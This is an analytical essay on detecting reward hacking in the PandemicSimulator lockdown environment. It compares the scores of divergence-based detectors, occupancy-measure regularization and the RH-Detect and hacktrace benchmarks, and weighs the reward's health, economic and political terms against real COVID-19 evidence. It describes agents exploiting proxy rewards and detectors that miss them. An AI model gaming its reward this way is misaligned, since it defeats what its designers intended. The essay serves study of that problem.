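H = √(½ Σ (√P − √Q)²)

The square roots of 0.8 and 0.1 are 0.894 and 0.316, which differ by 0.578. This difference occurs for both "raise" and "keep", so H = √(½ × 2 × 0.578²) = 0.578. Both measures are 0 when the policies agree completely and 1 when they have no action in common.

Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance treat small disagreements differently. If the unknown policy's probabilities were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0.004 and the Hellinger distance 0.054. The strong disagreement is about a hundred times as large as this weak one by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but only about eleven times as large by Hellinger distance.

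### Mean and range over a run

A detector has to turn the daily values into one score per policy. The *mean* averages them, and the *range* subtracts the smallest from the largest. The two can rank the same policies in opposite orders, as another invented example shows.

Policy A has only the weak disagreement above with the trusted policy on 196 of 200 days, but on the other four it favors raising the stage, with the strong disagreement above. Policy B is slightly more likely than the trusted policy to lower the stage on every day, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. Suppose that A's four increases come when almost nobody is ill, and that B's tendency to lower the stage does no harm.

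| | Policy A (harmful) | Policy B (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Mean Hellinger distance | 0.065 | 0.101 |
| Range of the Hellinger distance | 0.524 | 0 |

Both means make the harmless policy look more suspicious, because A's four bad days disappear among 196 ordinary ones. The range picks out A.

### What the scores amount to

Pan and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve for each detector. The curve shows the share of bad policies a detector catches and the share of acceptable ones it wrongly flags as the alarm threshold changes. The area under it is the share of all pairs of one bad and one acceptable policy in which the bad one gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50 per cent on average.

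With six bad and seven acceptable policies there are 42 such pairs, so the published percentages convert directly into counts.

| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence | 45.2% | 19 | 23 |
| Mean Hellinger distance | 59.5% | 25 | 17 |
| Range of the Hellinger distance | 88.1% | 37 | 5 |

A detector that scored policies at random would get 21 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 7. Neither mean differs noticeably from that, but the range got 37 pairs right. Only 19 of the 1,716 ways to place six bad policies in a ranking of 13 do at least this well, so a random detector would have a 1.1 per cent chance of doing so. Since Pan and colleagues tried three detectors, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck could be as high as 3.3 per cent. The range probably contains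 some real information, but a common approximation puts the standard error of its score at about 10 percentage points.

The ranking of the detectors also depends on a few policies. The two means differ by six pairs, and a single acceptable policy that moved from above all six bad ones to below them would close that gap. The mean and the range of the Hellinger distance differ by 12 pairs, which could come from two bad policies that each moved past six acceptable ones. Longer or more numerous rollouts would not help much, because they would only measure the same 13 policies more precisely.

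The area also depends on the labels, which rest on one person's judgement of how low the true reward must be for a policy to count as bad. Suppose that all five of the range detector's errors involve one bad policy with a low score. If a second author called that policy acceptable, the area would rise to 100 per cent, but if they instead called the bad policy with the highest score acceptable, it would fall to 75 per cent.

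Newer benchmarks for reward hacking are much larger. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests six language models as detectors and ran one of them on 4,602 cases. Its best detector reached an area under the curve of 0.962. *hacktrace* (2026) studies reward hacking in code generation by comparing good and bad attempts on 239 programming problems, and estimates its uncertainty by resampling the problems 2,000 times. Both studies use enough cases to tell similar detectors apart, though neither measures how well anyone can detect a bad lockdown policy.

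### Why the range may have done better

One possible explanation is that the bad policies disagree with the trusted one strongly, but only on a few days. Moving early from stage 0 to stage 4 can incur its whole political cost in four days. For most of the remaining 196 days, a policy that tightened too early may behave much like one that waited. Averaging over all 200 days dilutes the few large disagreements, which doesn't happen with the range because it depends only on the largest disagreement.

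The results only partly fit this hypothesis. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives strong disagreements more relative weight than the Hellinger distance does. In the invented example, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence would rank policy A as the more suspicious if it had five days of strong disagreement, whereas the mean Hellinger distance would do so only with about 18. If rare, strong disagreements distinguished the bad policies, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence should have detected them better than the mean Hellinger distance. It did worse, although a single policy could explain the difference.

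The range may also reflect the size of the network. Larger networks more often had a low true reward. If they also assigned more extreme probabilities to their actions, their largest disagreement with a small trusted network would be greater even if their policies were harmless. *RH-Detect* warns of a similar problem when a benchmark pools cases from several sources, because a detector can then score well by separating easy bad cases in one source from easy good cases in another. *hacktrace* avoids this by comparing attempts only within the same programming problem. The equivalent here would be to compare bad and acceptable networks of the same size, but 13 policies are probably too few for that. A simpler check would be to rank the policies by number of parameters alone and see whether that also gets about 37 pairs right.

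One could also test the decisive-days hypothesis by plotting the daily distance alongside the number of people counted as ill and checking whether the distance peaks on the days that incur a political cost.

### Different from the trusted policy, or worse?

None of the three detectors measures harm. Both distances are symmetric, so they stay the same when the two policies swap places. Suppose the trusted policy would raise the stage while three residents are ill, and the unknown policy would wait. Waiting avoids a political cost of 1.6. With the probabilities from the first example, the Hellinger distance would still be 0.578, the same as if the unknown policy had tightened too early and the trusted policy had waited.

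The detector could therefore flag a policy for being much better than the trusted one, which is acceptable but not necessarily the best. It could also miss a flaw in an unknown policy if the trusted policy has the same flaw.

Small differences in daily probabilities can also add up to a large difference in outcome. For example, over ten days on which fewer than five people count as ill, the trusted policy might always stay at stage 0, while the unknown policy has a 10 per cent chance each day of raising the stage. The Hellinger distance between the two policies is only 0.23 on each day, but the chance of at least one premature increase over the ten days is 65 per cent.

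Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an earlier version of *Correlated Proxies*, prove a version of this objection for the average divergence between action probabilities. They construct decision problems in which a policy almost identical to the reference loses nearly all the available reward, while the best policy is arbitrarily far from the reference. They also give the example of a robot that waters tomatoes in a small grid. The proxy gives it extra reward for standing at a sprinkler, from which every tomato appears to be watered. Measured by action probabilities, the policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer to the reference than the policy that waters the tomatoes best.

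### Comparing situations instead of actions

No later study appears to have published a score on Polynomaly's 13 lockdown policies. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested automatic detectors in 15 environments from Atari games, MuJoCo physics simulations and custom tasks. The detectors caught about 82 per cent of the real cases of reward hacking, and about 78 per cent of the cases they flagged were real.

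Laidlaw and colleagues ran the closest later test in the simulated town. They compared action probabilities with *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation. For example, an agent that tightens too early spends time at stage 3 with two known infections, which a cautious government rarely does. To estimate the divergence between the learned policy and the base policy, they trained a separate network to give high scores to situations from the learned policy and low scores to situations from the base policy. The average score approximates the divergence.

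Each training run was divided into ten segments to test whether occupancy measures or action probabilities better predicted reward hacking relative to the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, occupancy measures reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for action probabilities.

The 0.82 is surprising given Polynomaly's results, because both come from averages over action probabilities. It suggests that such averages can be useful in this simulator, and that the poor scores of 45.2 and 59.5 per cent may be partly due to the trusted policy or the small collection. But the later test was probably easier. Laidlaw and colleagues included runs that penalised the agent for diverging from the base policy. A strong penalty both keeps divergence low and prevents hacking, so low divergence and the absence of hacking occur together partly by design. The ten segments from the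 same run are also not independent cases.

If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average rewards of two policies cannot differ by more than the total difference between their occupancy measures. A policy whose occupancy measure is close to the base policy's therefore cannot be much worse, whatever the true reward is. The corresponding limit for action probabilities is looser by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Neither limit shows that a policy far from the base policy is bad, because it could also be much better.

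The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds in the simulated town, because a single day can reduce the true reward so much. Two premature increases take up about 1 per cent of a 192-day episode but can lower that reward by 20 points.

A designer without the true reward can nevertheless use the measure to help choose how strongly to penalise divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues tried choosing the penalty strength at which divergence dropped most sharply from the next weaker setting. With occupancy measures over situations, this rule gave a median true reward of −10.60, close to the −10.24 they got by using the true reward to pick the best strength. With action probabilities, it gave −23.10, nearer to the result of training with no penalty.

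These methods still treat distance from the base policy as the warning sign, but an agent trained on the true reward also departs from that policy and does far better. A town that rejected every unfamiliar policy might therefore reject the better one too. Someone has to judge the outcomes to tell harmful departures from beneficial ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build such judgements into their repair method. A reviewer with a Polynomaly-style detector could do something similar by examining the days when the two policies disagree most and judging which choice was better justified.

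## Do the health and economic terms match real lockdown decisions?

A reviewer choosing between two lockdown decisions has to weigh hospital patients against closed shops. The rewards used with PandemicSimulator do this with weights that the experimenters chose themselves. Several governments and economists have stated their aims in the pandemic or estimated what an infection or a closure cost, and the health, economic and stability terms can be compared with their figures.

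### Austin's limit on hospital patients

The closest real counterpart is the staged alert system that Austin, Texas, introduced in May 2020. Two of its designers, Spencer Fox and Lauren Ancel Meyers, also co-authored the simulator. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team chose the system's rules for a metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people.

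The system has four stages: blue, yellow, orange and red. The city tightens restrictions when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions rises above a trigger, and relaxes them when it falls below the same trigger. To find the triggers, the team simulated 300 epidemics and looked for the cheapest set that kept intensive-care demand within capacity in at least 95 per cent of them. They found triggers of 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red, then compared these with other rules on 300 new epidemics.

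| Rule | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's optimised triggers | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, but with only yellow and red | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised to protect total hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| France's thresholds, based on intensive-care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard Global Health Institute's thresholds, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

Austin's planners limited the risk of hospital overflow to 5 per cent, and no economic saving could justify exceeding that limit. The designers' reward instead applies a penalty for each patient, which economic savings can outweigh. However, Austin's limit treats one patient over capacity on one day the same as hundreds for weeks, while the designers' penalty grows with each extra patient.

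Pan and colleagues' true reward is further from Austin's goal because it has no term for hospital capacity. This omission matters because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a surge also endangers hospital staff and people with cancer or heart disease who can't get timely care. The simulated town has no such patients, so even a count of its deaths would leave out theirs.

The town's hospital is also very large, with ten beds per 1,000 residents. At that ratio, Austin would have about 22,000 beds. In June 2020, Austin's hospitals estimated that they could take 1,500 COVID-19 patients, 331 of them in intensive care. The agent can therefore let a much larger outbreak develop before the hospital overflows. The simulated hospital's capacity never changes, while Austin's intensive-care estimate fell to 200 beds in October 2020 as other patients filled beds and staff ran short.

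Austin's signal, hospital admissions, would not work in a town this small, because a single admission in a week equals about 314 a day when scaled up to Austin's population, far above the trigger for red.

In practice, the system narrowly succeeded. Austin moved to red on 23 December 2020, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked slightly below 200 on 12 January. The red stage lasted 48 days, over three times the median in the simulations, which had assumed the original capacity and triggers. By late March, the county had recorded 73 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 across Texas. The alert system may partly explain the lower death rate, but the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in age, income or behaviour.

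### Deaths, life-years and dollars

Protecting hospitals and preventing deaths are different goals. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler system for Austin that switched between lockdown and a relaxed state. They projected its effects up to September 2021, assuming the city sheltered high-risk residents very effectively throughout.

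| Strategy | Days of lockdown | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent lockdown | 555 | 81 |
| Lockdown triggered by hospital admissions | 135 | 2,929 |
| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957 |

The triggered lockdown kept hospitals within capacity but reduced deaths by only 28 compared with no further lockdown. That figure understates the benefit, because the projection leaves out deaths from hospital overflow. Without further lockdown, about 23,000 patients would have gone without critical care. If a tenth of them had died as a result, the difference would have been over 2,000 deaths.

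Duque and colleagues write that their strategy is "not designed to minimize morbidity and mortality". Compared with permanent lockdown, it results in 420 fewer days of restrictions and 2,848 more deaths, or almost seven more deaths for each day of restrictions avoided. They ruled out permanent lockdown as unattainable, so they did not have to say whether this trade-off was worthwhile.

Economists usually address such questions with the *value of a statistical life*, the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk, the value is $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use. An alternative is to count *life-years*, so that a death at 40 weighs more than a death at 80. The choice can matter a lot. When Duque and colleagues assumed less effective sheltering, expected deaths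 more than doubled, but the share among people aged 65 and over rose from 39 to 55 per cent, so each death would have meant fewer lost years of life on average. Neither the designers' reward nor the true reward can reflect this difference in age, because a patient of any age occupies one bed.

*Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Mai, Gupta and colleagues, presents a benchmark that puts prices on several kinds of harm. They built it in consultation with public health officials, whose organisation they do not name. The table applies their prices to an unrestricted epidemic in the simulated town, using the earlier estimates of its size and assuming that every patient gets a bed.

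| Harm | Price | Amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of infection | $173 per person | About 6,000 | $1.04 million |
| Deaths | $100,000 each | About 8 | $0.80 million |
| Days in hospital | $250 per person | About 550 | $0.14 million |

The true reward penalises only critical cases, which correspond to the smallest of the three amounts, about 7 per cent of the total. Leaving out infections and deaths matters less if they rise and fall with hospital days, because a larger weight on hospital days could then account for all three. The total is about $3,600 per hospital day over 550 days, or about $148,000 per hospital day if each death is valued at $10 million.

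### What a day of lockdown costs

Under the true reward, one day of full lockdown (stage 4) is as bad as ten patient-days of critical illness. At $3,600 per patient-day, this is equivalent to a cost of $36,000 for the town.

Mai and colleagues' prices for restrictions give a far lower figure. They count $1.80 a day for each person affected by a school or workplace closure, and five cents a day for each person wearing a mask. If every resident wore a mask and was affected by one closure, stage 4 would cost $1,850 a day. The cost of lockdown in the true reward would then be about twenty times too high relative to health.

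But $1.80 is very little for a lost working day. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021), which used a system called the AI Economist to study restrictions in US states, puts a worker's average daily output at about $321. If 600 of the town's residents work, they produce about $192,000 a day. Stage 4 would cost $36,000 a day if it put 19 per cent of them out of work, and that share is plausible for a stage that closes offices, shops, bars and restaurants.

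The true reward's weight is therefore defensible if a death is valued at $100,000 and a closure costs the workers' lost output. It is much harder to defend at $10 million per death, because ten patient-days would then cost about $1.5 million, nearly eight times the town's daily output, and the formula would make lockdown look far too expensive.

The relative costs of the stages also differ. Yang and colleagues multiply the daily cost by ten at each step, so a day in red costs as much as ten in orange. In the simulator, a day at stage 4 costs only about one and a half times as much as a day at stage 3. An agent with Austin's costs would accept long periods of moderate restrictions to avoid a short period of the strictest ones. However, Yang and colleagues do not derive the factor of ten from economic data, so it is not a measurement, and neither is the simulator's exponent of 1.5.

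### Voluntary caution

All these calculations assume that restrictions cause the economic loss. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, found that most customers stayed away for reasons other than the restrictions. They used mobile-phone records of visits to 2.25 million US businesses between March and mid-May 2020 to compare similar businesses in the same commuting area under different local rules. Someone living near a county line could reach shops on either side, so a difference in visits between the two sides probably came from the rules.

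Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explain only 7 of those points, according to *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, the journal version. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect and followed the number of local deaths. Customers also moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, as people afraid of infection would. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly. The orders did shift trade from restaurants and bars to grocery stores, and from "nonessential" to "essential" businesses.

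PandemicSimulator's residents take no such precautions, which affects the economic term in two ways. At stage 0 the formula gives no economic loss, but a real town in a severe outbreak would lose much of its trade even without an order. When the agent reopens, the full stage cost disappears at once, but real customers may stay home until they feel safe. *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that lifting restrictions does little for growth while people still fear infection.

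Voluntary caution would also reduce the benefit of lockdowns, not just their economic cost. Frightened residents meet fewer people even without an order, so an order would prevent fewer infections than it does in the simulator. Whether the cost or the benefit shrinks more depends on the town. It is clearer that infections themselves damage the economy, so a more realistic economic term would rise with visible illness at every stage. This would give the agent another reason to keep the outbreak small.

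The 7-point estimate covers visits to businesses in one spring, not total output, and it provides little information about offices or factories. Comparing neighbouring counties also removes any effect they share. If one county's order frightened people in the next, for example, the method would count their reaction as voluntary.

The AI Economist has the same gap as PandemicSimulator, even though Trott and colleagues fitted it to real data. Its unemployment model responds only to the strictness of state restrictions. Strict rules and public fear both peaked in the spring of 2020, so the fitted model may attribute job losses to the rules that fear would have caused anyway. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a spurious link because they have no data from a world with different rules.

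### What changing the rules costs

The stability penalty matches real lockdown decisions least closely. Governments and modellers agree that rules should not change too often, but none of the studies discussed here measures how much harm a change does. Most only limit how often rules can change. Austin's model keeps each stage for at least 14 days, and states in the AI Economist must wait 28 days between changes to their restrictions.

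A minimum duration can affect decisions much more than a small penalty for changing stage. Suppose the agent needs stage 4 for a single day and would otherwise stay at stage 3. Under the simulator's formula, that day adds a total penalty of 0.075, including both changes of stage. If stage 4 had to last 14 days, the total would be 0.53, seven times as much. An agent under Austin's rule therefore needs stronger evidence before tightening restrictions.

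Austin's experience suggests that surprise may matter more than the number of changes. When the estimate of intensive-care capacity fell in October 2020, the planners concluded that the orange and red stages should begin at lower admission levels. To avoid undermining public trust, the city delayed the announcement until admissions started to rise, but left enough time to win support before the new triggers took effect. The simulator's penalty would not apply to this revision, because it changed the rule for choosing a stage without changing the current stage.

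Frequent changes might also make people less willing to comply. Trott and colleagues suggest that a second strict period may work less well than the first because people are tired of restrictions, but neither their model nor PandemicSimulator includes this effect. If fatigue is the main problem, it belongs in the simulation of residents' behaviour, where it would weaken later lockdowns. A fixed deduction from the reward is a poor substitute.

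### Learning the weights from past decisions

If nobody can agree on a price for a death or a closure, one option is to infer it from what governments did. Trott and colleagues tried this for the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. They gave each state a health index H, based on deaths, and an economic index E, based on output. With no restrictions, H is 0 and E is 1, and with the strictest restrictions H is 1 and E is 0. The state's welfare is

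F = αH + (1 − α)E,

where α is the priority it gives to health.

To find α, they first assumed that the best attainable combinations lie on a curve, E = (1 − H)ˣ, and chose x so that the curve passed through the state's actual result. They then set α to the value at which that result has the highest welfare on the curve. For a curve that bulges outwards, this gives

α / (1 − α) = xE / (1 − H).

One objection is that the method treats every past decision as correct and so copies past mistakes. We can see when this happens by comparing three hypothetical governments that have the same priorities, only one of which handles the epidemic well.

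| Government | H | E | Inferred α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the epidemic well | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| Acts late, with more deaths for the same economic loss | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Wrongly believes the virus is mild and restricts little | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.28 |

The late response hardly changes the inferred priority, because the method assumes that this government faced worse options. The mistaken belief makes the inferred priority on health much lower, even though that government valued health as much as the others did. An agent trained on the result would repeat its leniency even with accurate information about the virus.

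However, the AI Economist's learned policies differed from the states' real decisions, even with weights inferred to reflect governments' priorities. They imposed stricter measures at the start and eased them sooner, which led to fewer deaths but somewhat higher average unemployment. At these weights, they raised welfare by 4.7 per cent at the federal level and improved it in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. The AI Economist's welfare formula has no political term, and PandemicSimulator agents trained without the political cost also learned to tighten restrictions early.

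These improvements also undermine the method, because no learned policy could have beaten the real results at the same weights if those results had been the best attainable. Some of the difference may be due to the test period, which was a few months longer than the period used to infer the weights, but at least some states probably made avoidable errors. Trott and colleagues advise anyone designing real restrictions to state the priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

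Past decisions can also influence an agent through its training data. Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, trained an agent on records from 186 countries. They took their reward weights from an earlier paper, with 2 for reducing infections and 1 each for reducing deaths and increasing recoveries. Although the reward has no economic or stability term to discourage a permanent strict lockdown, the agent never chose one. In 57 per cent of its decisions it combined limits on gatherings with a suspension of flights, and in 41 per cent it only suspended flights.

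Abdollahi and colleagues describe this as a learned preference for balanced measures. But countries may have imposed strict lockdowns mainly when their outbreaks were already severe. The data would then link lockdowns with bad results even if lockdowns hadn't caused them, and the agent would learn to avoid lockdowns because of that link.

Rewarding recoveries is also risky, because only someone who has been infected can recover. If "infections" means people who are currently ill, each new case lowers the score by 2, but each recovery raises it by 3: 2 for the fall in infections and 1 for the recovery itself. A resident who caught the virus and recovered would then add 1 more to the score than one who stayed healthy. The paper also describes the terms as changes in rates, which would alter this calculation, so it is unclear whether the agent could exploit the flaw.

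The agent scored higher than the governments, but on a formula that the governments were not trying to maximise. Abdollahi and colleagues note that the agent had also learned from complete historical records, while officials faced a new disease under economic and political constraints that the model omits.

### Showing the trade-off instead of fixing it

Fixed weights hide a tradeoff between health and the economy that officials might prefer to decide themselves. A *Pareto frontier* shows this tradeoff as the set of results in which one goal can't be improved without sacrificing another. Preventing more deaths, for example, would mean losing more output. Chen and Zilka's multi-objective method is meant to find such a set.

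Trott and colleagues come close to this by training agents with many different weights and plotting the resulting health and economic indices. When they quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, its average spending on direct payments rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion, because payments made states more willing to accept strict measures. An official who had thought a fourfold increase reasonable might reconsider after seeing how much spending it led to.

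The same exercise in PandemicSimulator would mean training agents with a range of health weights and plotting patient-days against the cost of restrictions. The plot would show whether a small change to the true reward's health weight of 10 makes a large difference to the results. But it would only cover goals that someone has put into the model, and training on weighted sums can miss compromises where the curve bends inward. Austin's approach is simpler to explain to the public. It fixes an acceptable risk to hospitals and then minimises the cost of restrictions, although somebody still has to choose that risk, which Austin set at 5 per cent.

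### Schools, unequal burdens and vaccines

Some consequences of a lockdown appear in none of PandemicSimulator's rewards. Lost schooling is one, because the formulas penalize each stage as a whole. Mai and colleagues price school closures separately, at $1.80 per affected person per day, but they use the same figure for workplaces and add nothing for learning lost over a long closure.

The rewards also don't account for who bears the losses. A stage carries the same penalty whether it affects office staff who can work from home or waiters who can't. Trott and colleagues likewise model a country where the pandemic and the restrictions affect everyone in the same way, because they lacked detailed data. Salesforce, where the AI Economist was developed, commissioned an outside human rights assessment before releasing the work. The assessment warned that a simulation without separate data on race,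 gender or age could lead to discrimination, and that its "veneer of precision and objectivity" might make officials trust it too much.

The economic measure in Austin's earlier plan counts only the days when the whole city is locked down, so it leaves out the burden of sheltering high-risk residents. The plan's 135 days of lockdown depend on keeping about 547,000 of these residents, a quarter of the population, under severe restrictions for well over a year, until September 2021. If sheltering reduced their risk by 80 per cent instead of 95, the city would need 346 days of lockdown.

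If a vaccine is on its way, a lockdown that delays infections can prevent them altogether, but otherwise it may only move them to a later month. PandemicSimulator has no vaccine. In Mai and colleagues' benchmark, vaccination is possible from the start at $40 per person, and the best plan they illustrate relies on vaccines and masks for about 150 days without closing schools or workplaces. The agent's plans there cost about $81 million on average for a population of two million, while a plan with early, strict closures cost almost $1.6 billion. Closures look so wasteful in that benchmark partly because the alternatives are cheap.

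PandemicSimulator's episodes have a fixed length, which may unintentionally have the same effect as a vaccine arriving on the last day. Infections after that day do not lower the agent's score, so postponing them past it scores as well as preventing them. An agent that learns to use this may favour a long delay that makes sense only if a vaccine really does arrive when the episode ends.

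## Is early lockdown politically costly?

Governments and economists have put figures on hospital overflow, deaths and closed businesses. None of the sources discussed so far offers a comparable estimate of political cost, yet this term is the only reason why the larger networks' policy counts as a failure. Those networks tightened restrictions early and kept both hospital use and the average stage low. To conclude that they did badly, one has to accept three claims:

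1. Tightening restrictions while few infections are visible provokes unrest.
2. That unrest is a cost that belongs in the reward.
3. The cost is larger than the gain in health and the economy.

Pan and colleagues write that early restrictions "may" be politically costly because they "may foment public unrest", but the formula applies the penalty every time.

### What Boettke and Powell argue

For the link to unrest, Pan and colleagues cite "The political economy of the COVID-19 pandemic", a 2021 article by the economists Peter Boettke and Benjamin Powell. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the article at length in *Political economy of the pandemic response* (2021).

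In those passages, Boettke and Powell object to lockdowns as inefficient. Young and healthy people who go out endanger the old and infirm, but restricting the young to protect the old harms the young. Millions of people can't bargain over who should give way, so Boettke and Powell would place the burden on whoever can avoid the harm with the least sacrifice, which they think is the old and infirm. They would also rather tax risky activities than ban them, because no regulator knows how much a family visit or a church service is worth to the people involved.

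If this is right, lockdowns are too great a burden however many people are visibly ill. That would justify a higher stage cost on every day of restrictions, but not a special penalty for tightening early. The argument also assumes that sheltering vulnerable people is a small burden, which is doubtful because Austin's plan would have confined a quarter of the population for well over a year.

The quoted passages on public opinion are evidence against the claim they are meant to support. Boettke and Powell write that politicians and the media kept much of the public alarmed, and that alarmed people demanded interventions. These people would be unlikely to riot over the restrictions they had demanded.

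The article does support the broader point that officials' incentives can differ from the public interest. But Boettke and Powell treat this difference as a source of bad decisions, which is a reason to keep politicians' incentives out of a planner's reward.

### Public support before and after lockdowns

*The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses an online survey that ran in 15 Western European countries from 2 March to 3 April 2020. Seven of those countries began a national lockdown during that time: Italy, Spain, Austria, France, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The survey firm sent invitations in batches, so some people in each of the seven answered before the lockdown and others after it. The two groups were similar in age, education and political leaning, so the researchers treat the difference between their answers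 as an effect of the lockdown.

After a lockdown began, the share of people who intended to vote for the party of the prime minister or president rose by about 4 percentage points. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3 per cent of the full scale. School and workplace closures had no measurable effect.

Bol and colleagues think citizens saw the lockdowns as necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them. If so, people were rewarding the decision rather than its results, because a lockdown takes weeks to reduce deaths.

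The survey can't show how long this support lasted, since it closed ten days after the Dutch lockdown began and three weeks after the Italian one. It also measures average support, which can rise while a minority becomes angry enough to protest.

These results are also hard to apply to the simulated town. Pan and colleagues are concerned with restrictions imposed without clear signs of infection, and people in these seven countries had seen plenty of signs. But the formula defines visibility much more narrowly, with a threshold of 0.5 per cent of the population, or 300,000 people in a country of 60 million. Recorded cases in all seven countries were far below that share when the lockdowns began. If the formula counts test results, these governments would have incurred close to the maximum penalty for measures that made them more popular.

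New Zealand comes closer to the case that Pan and colleagues describe. In late March 2020, the country of five million went into full lockdown with about 200 known cases and no deaths. The governing party won an outright majority that October. One election is weak evidence, especially since voters knew by then that the lockdown had worked, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large and automatic political penalty for acting early.

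Unrest did occur elsewhere. In April 2020, armed protesters entered Michigan's state capitol after the disease had killed more than 3,000 people in the state. Tens of thousands marched in Berlin that August, when German case numbers were well below their spring peak and the government had relaxed many rules. The Michigan protest shows that visible illness does not prevent unrest. The Berlin march fits the idea that people resent restrictions when few are ill, but the marchers were objecting to rules already in force, and the formula penalises only new ones.

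There is still a plausible argument for the first claim. *Liberté, Égalité, Crédibilité*, an experimental study of citizens' views in eight countries, starts from the idea that people may tolerate limits on their liberty more readily when they can see a gain in safety. When an early lockdown succeeds, that gain is hard to see because the outbreak never happens. One of the study's hypotheses is that a strict response becomes more attractive if international health agencies judge it effective. A government could therefore lose less public support by explaining its reasons, which the agent in PandemicSimulator cannot do.

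Support may also change over time. *Public Health Policy as Public Choice Failure*, a law article on the United States, argues that officials put appeasing a "pandemic-weary public" in the short term ahead of long-term welfare when they decided on vaccines, masks and ventilation. Such weariness builds up over months, which, together with the European survey, suggests that governments have the most goodwill at the beginning. The political term has the opposite pattern, because it weighs most at the start of the first wave and may never apply again.

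A better test of the first claim would compare regions that were under the same national lockdown but had very different numbers of cases. If people resent restrictions when they see little illness, support and compliance should have fallen in the least affected regions compared with the worst affected ones. Bol and colleagues controlled for national deaths, which can't reveal such a difference within a country.

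### Three meanings of political cost

Even if early restrictions cause resentment, it matters what kind of loss this is. One of the language model's descriptions of the true reward for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mixes several reasons against tightening while infections are low. One is that it "looks bad politically and socially", which is mainly about the government's reputation. Another is that restrictions feel more burdensome to people who see no immediate threat, which is about the people living under the rules.

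People suffer under lockdown when they can't see their families or when a rule seems pointless to them, and a planner who cares about their welfare should count this harm. It lasts as long as the restrictions do, so a penalty only on the day of tightening misses most of it. A daily penalty that rises when few people are ill would be a better measure.

People who think a lockdown was unjustified may ignore the next one. *Satisfaction with pandemic management and compliance with public health measures* supports this concern. It uses a household survey in Germany to link satisfaction with the government's handling of the crisis to higher compliance, and concludes that this makes mild measures more effective and could prevent the need for stricter ones. However, people who were inclined to comply anyway may also have been more satisfied, so the survey does not show which one causes the other.

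If the concern is public consent, the simulation should model it, like fatigue, through residents' behaviour. If unpopular decisions made residents less compliant, infections would rise, and the agent would learn to maintain consent in order to protect health. Adding a separate political term to the reward would then count the same loss twice.

Loss of consent also can't explain the size of the penalty. In the worst case for the town's health, residents would ignore every later restriction and the epidemic would run unchecked, lowering the true reward by about 5.5. A single increase in restrictions with nobody counted as ill lowers it by 10. The rest of the penalty would have to come from harms outside the epidemic, such as violence or a distrust of government that lasts into later crises. These harms are possible, but the simulator doesn't represent them.

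A government may fear that an early lockdown will lose it votes and remove it from office. *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* first models a benevolent government that cares only about social welfare, then adds the wish to stay in office as a separate extension. The true reward does not separate the two. A public health planner might rightly ignore votes, since an adviser who recommended a later lockdown to save the governing party a few seats would be failing at the job. Votes carry some information about what citizens want, but a planner who cares about that can count the harm to citizens directly.

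The European survey suggests that if the term stood for votes, it would need the opposite sign, at least in the short run. An agent rewarded for the governing party's popularity might impose a lockdown to gain 4 points.

### The price of waiting

The third claim, that the political cost of acting early outweighs the benefits, depends on how large those benefits are. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), concluded that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late". It found that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 undoubtedly saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what those governments had done and failed to do.

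Ministers introduced the first lockdown on 23 March 2020. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) reports the inquiry's estimate that starting on 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, or 48 per cent of those in the first wave up to July. That implies a total of roughly 48,000 first-wave deaths.

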